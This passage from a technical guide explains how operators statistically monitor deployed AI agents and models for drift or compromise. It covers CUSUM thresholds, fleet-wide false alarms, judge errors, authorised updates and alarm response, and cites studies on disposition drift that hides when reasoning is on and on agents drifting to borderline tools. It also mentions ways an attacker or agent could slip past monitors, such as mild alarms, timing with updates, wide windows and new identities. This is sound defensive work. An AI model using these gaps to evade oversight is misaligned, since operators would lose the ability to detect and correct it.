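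A limit as low as 0.002 causes a different problem because it triggers alarms for changes too small to matter. Evidently AI's defaults address this by switching methods as the reference data grows. With up to 1,000 reference observations, the tool runs a significance test at the 5% level, and above 1,000 it checks whether a distance measure has reached 0.1. An operator who extends the reference data past 1,000 observations therefore changes the meaning of an alarm from a statistically significant difference to a difference of at least a set size.

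PSI also treats improvement and decline alike, and it becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two datasets. It suits quantities with no good or bad direction, such as the share of calls that go to each tool. For a trust score, a CUSUM against the same fixed reference detects a change sooner because it doesn't need a full window of data.

### Measurements on deployed models and agents

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested 189 commercial language model endpoints, meaning particular models as particular providers serve them. Every hour for more than four months, the study sent each endpoint a single letter and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. Its test compared the latest 24 samples with the 24 before them and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations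 above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. The test found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, but no provider confirmed any of the changes. This method is suited to detecting the replacement of one model by another, but it would rarely detect a change spread over weeks.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used a fixed reference instead. They looked for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words, because even a tiny change in the model can then alter which word it produces. They took 50 reference samples for each prompt, then three new ones a day for 23 days, on 53 endpoints. Eight endpoints showed a persistent change, and a provider's public changelog confirmed one of them. A change had to last at least four days to count as persistent, so the method was slow to confirm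 changes. Neither method shows whether the model has become better or worse, so a detection should trigger tests of the model's behaviour.

To measure behaviour directly, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varied the share of harmful advice, and asked each version 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. Every version answered the full set twice, to show how much results differ when the model has not changed. Two of the 40 comparisons between repeat runs showed a difference at the 5% level, the number expected by chance.

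With these questions, the smallest drift Kaplan could detect 80% of the time was about 3 percentage points for a model that reasoned before answering and 6.5 to 11 points otherwise. Detecting drift half as large equally often takes four times as many questions. Operators who report "no drift" should also report the smallest drift their test could reliably detect.

The reasoning model's drift was also hard to detect with reasoning on. After training on advice that was 75% harmful, it gave aligned answers about self-interest 1.2 points less often than a version trained on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points worse. In a preliminary run, scores for individual aspects of behaviour changed, but the overall score across all seven did not. The monitor should therefore run a fixed set of test questions with reasoning on and off, and use a separate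 detector for each aspect. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, so the study provides little evidence of how often it occurs in deployed models.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) collected 2,823 task records from agents using real tools. The main monitor learned to predict the next step of a healthy run and used a CUSUM to add up its prediction errors. Its detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than that of a test without memory when at least nine steps remained after the failure began, but 9 points higher when three or fewer remained.

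Evidence on gradual drift in agents still comes mostly from simulation, including the figures in *Agent Drift*. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) tested an agent that used a script in place of a language model. Over 200 steps, the agent shifted from mostly safe tools to permitted but borderline ones. Comparing its behavior with a fixed baseline revealed the shift after about 126 steps, when safe tools had fallen from 75% of calls to about 37%. Rule enforcement never triggered because the agent broke no rules.

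### False alarms across a fleet

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 100 actions a day, and each agent's detector averages 10,000 healthy actions between false alarms. One agent then produces a false alarm every 100 days on average, but the whole fleet produces 10 a day. If one agent a month is compromised, the team gets about 300 false alarms for every true one.

Raising a CUSUM's alarm limit reduces false alarms with much less delay than smoothing over a longer window. Moving the limit, h, from 0.37 to 0.48 cuts the fleet's false alarms from ten a day to one and delays detection of a 0.05 fall by about five actions. Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring* suggests a larger time window to avoid alerts caused by low sample counts. This does reduce those alerts, but if the window grows from a day to a week, with one check at the end of each, an agent taken over just after a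 check can take 700 actions before the next one instead of 100.

Ranking alarms lets a team with limited time read the most important ones first. A sensible ranking considers both how strong the evidence is and how much harm the agent's permissions allow. Alarms should also move up as they age, or an attacker who triggers only mild ones could stay at the bottom of the list indefinitely.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms if it uses new evidence. After a drift alarm, the monitor could average the agent's next 20 raw scores and confirm the alarm if the average is below 0.88. A healthy agent's average falls below that about 4% of the time, compared with more than 99% for an agent whose mean has dropped to 0.85. The test would reduce ten false alarms a day to fewer than one, but add a delay of about five hours. It doesn't work for a single harmful action, since the next 20 actions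 may be harmless.

The second test can also be a different kind of check. Dubey wrote one that recalculates an agent's stated total from the results its tools returned. On one set of episodes, it caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms in 17%. Dubey's check only applies to tasks with an answer that software can recalculate.

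**Controlling the false discovery rate** limits the expected share of reported agents that are healthy. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that a long average run length instead controls roughly how many false alarms occur in a period, regardless of their share of all alarms. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that the two aims conflict, because any detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm on a completely healthy fleet, and everything it reports at that moment is false.

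Their compromise allows the error to grow with the time spent monitoring. At a level of 0.0001 per action, a report that comes after an average of 1,000 actions per agent has a false discovery rate of at most 10%. The method gives each agent an e-detector, the betting-style statistic described earlier, and reports the k agents with the most evidence if each has a value of at least

1,000 / (0.0001 × k)

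An alarm requires a value of 10 million for one agent alone, or 1 million each for ten agents that go wrong together. A separate detector with a run length of 10,000 requires only 10,000. In the running example, with bets suited to a fall of 0.05, detection takes roughly 32 actions for one agent, 28 for ten, and 18 for the separate detector. The longer delay seems acceptable for drift alarms, but it is too slow for a sudden collapse, which should keep its own alarm.

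### What disrupts a running detector

#### Late labels

The true outcome of an action may be known only weeks later, when a customer disputes a payment or an engineer finds a bug. For a bank's loan model that predicts defaults over 12 months, the wait can be a year. If outcomes take 14 days to arrive, an agent that takes 100 actions a day will take 1,400 more after its first bad action before the detector receives that action's outcome.

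Two signs of delayed labels are that recent scores keep getting worse each time the operator rechecks them, and that alarms coincide with the arrival of a batch of labels. The operator should store each label under the date of the action and recalculate the CUSUM from that date. A second detector can run on evidence that is available immediately, such as the judge's score or the agent's choice of tools.

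#### Errors by the judge

Dubey tested an AI judge on 161 prompts. It caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases, although an earlier part of the analysis had assumed 90% and 2%. These errors make a change in an agent's failure rate look smaller. If the real rate rises from 2% to 10%, the flag rate rises only from 6.2% to 10.2%. The pass/fail CUSUM described earlier needed about 80 actions to detect that rise from perfect labels. With this judge, it would need about 600, even after retuning.

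Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. The example shows that this is true of the direction of a change but not its size. Kaplan also found that the judge caused only 2–16% of the variability in a comparison, and that rescoring 600 replies gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Those figures measure the judge's consistency, and a consistent judge can still miss the same failures every time.

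A change in the judge shifts the scores of many unrelated agents on the same day. Rescoring the anchor set described earlier will confirm it. Checks that need no judge also help. *ContextEcho* (2026) compares judged changes in a model's persona with simple measures, such as reply length and whether the model obeyed an instruction to output a single command. Red Hat excludes tool failures from scoring, because a broken service is not evidence about the agent.

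#### Daily and weekly cycles

If alarms cluster at the same hour or on the same weekday, the cause is probably a regular cycle in the workload. Google's sample compares each day with the previous one, so it compares Saturday with Friday and Monday with Sunday. An offset of seven days fixes this by comparing each day with the same weekday a week earlier. With a CUSUM, the operator can keep a separate healthy mean for each hour and add up the shortfalls from those means.

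#### Authorised changes

A new model, prompt or setting can change an agent's scores as abruptly as an attack. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, released a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to be brief. Each change affected different users at different times, so they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. At first, Anthropic found users' complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its tests didn't reproduce the problems. A wider set of tests later showed that the instruction to be brief had lowered one result by 3%.

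Recording the version of the model, prompt, settings and judge with every score makes shifts caused by an update much easier to find. If an update affects a fifth of the traffic and lowers its scores by 0.05, the overall mean falls by only 0.01, but the mean for the new version falls by the full 0.05. A gradual rollout also helps because operators can compare agents on the old and new versions over the same period.

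Alarm limits set before a large model update may be useless afterward. Dubey calibrated a monitor on one model and ran it on another doing the same tasks. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failures hardly better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.527. Recalibrating on the new model increased the area to 0.885.

The operator should approve a new baseline only after testing the new version on a fixed set of tasks, and should keep the old baseline for comparison. If an alarm coincides with an update, the update is a likely cause, but an attacker may choose the same moment. CloudWatch lets users exclude deployment periods from its training data, which keeps unusual behavior out of the baseline while leaving the alarms on.

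#### New identities

An agent with a bad record can return under a new name. One sign is a new agent that appears soon after a demotion, with the same owner, credentials or task as the demoted agent. Another is a fleet average that rises although no individual agent has improved, because the worst records have disappeared. As with violation budgets, the remedy is to attach the record to the owner or the credentials. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe a similar policy at the internet company Cloudflare, which verifies bots that identify themselves honestly and withdraws that status if they abuse it.

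New agents have no baseline of their own. Until they have a few hundred scores, the monitor can use the baseline of established agents that do the same job, with wider limits.

### Responding to an alarm

An alarm from the Shewhart test means something may be badly wrong now, so the system should suspend the agent's dangerous permissions at once, and the operator can investigate afterwards. For full isolation, AWS recommends saving the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, blocking its credentials, and then warning the workflows that depend on it. Stopping the program isn't enough, because someone could restart it with the same credentials.

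AWS also recommends that more than one person approve the agent's return and that teams rehearse the procedure every quarter. For accidental failures, a milder response may be enough. Dubey restarted flagged runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, which rescued 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% for trying again.

A drift alarm is less urgent per action, but the harm may go back a long way. The reviewer needs to know when the decline started, and a CUSUM provides an estimate at no extra cost. The change probably began just after the total was last at zero. For the step change that the CUSUM is designed to detect, this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. With k = 0.025 and h = 0.25:

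| Action | Raw score | Shortfall minus k | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 103 | 0.90 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 104 | 0.82 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 105 | 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.130 |
| 106 | 0.84 | 0.035 | 0.165 |
| 107 | 0.78 | 0.095 | 0.260 (alarm) |

The estimated start is action 104, so the review should cover everything from there on.

When drift is slow, the estimated start is too late, because the total stays near zero until the shortfall exceeds k. If scores fall by 0.0003 per action from action 1 onward, without noise, the total doesn't leave zero until action 84, and the alarm comes on action 124. The reviewer should therefore keep looking back to the last long stretch in which the average matched the baseline. Scores recorded after the decline began must also be removed from any self-updating baseline.

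#### When to reset the total

The CUSUM total should return to zero when the review finds a false alarm, or when the operator approves a new baseline after an authorised change. After a repair, restarting at h/2 gives the head start described earlier. The alarm should stay open until one of these events occurs.

Automatic resets can hide a lasting problem. After a permanent fall of 0.05, a CUSUM that resets itself raises a new alarm about every ten actions, and an operator who closes each one separately may never notice that they have the same cause. If the software can't avoid resetting, it should at least count the alarms for each agent.

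*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) proposes a CUSUM for groups of agents that resets after each alarm and adjusts its alarm limit to keep the alarm rate constant. The published formula has a sign error that raises the limit after every observation without an alarm and lowers it after an alarm, so the limit climbs until the detector stops responding. Reversing the sign fixes this, but a limit adjusted to keep the alarm rate constant will still rise during a real and lasting decline, when the extra alarms are correct. It is safer to set the limit from healthy data and change it only after a review.
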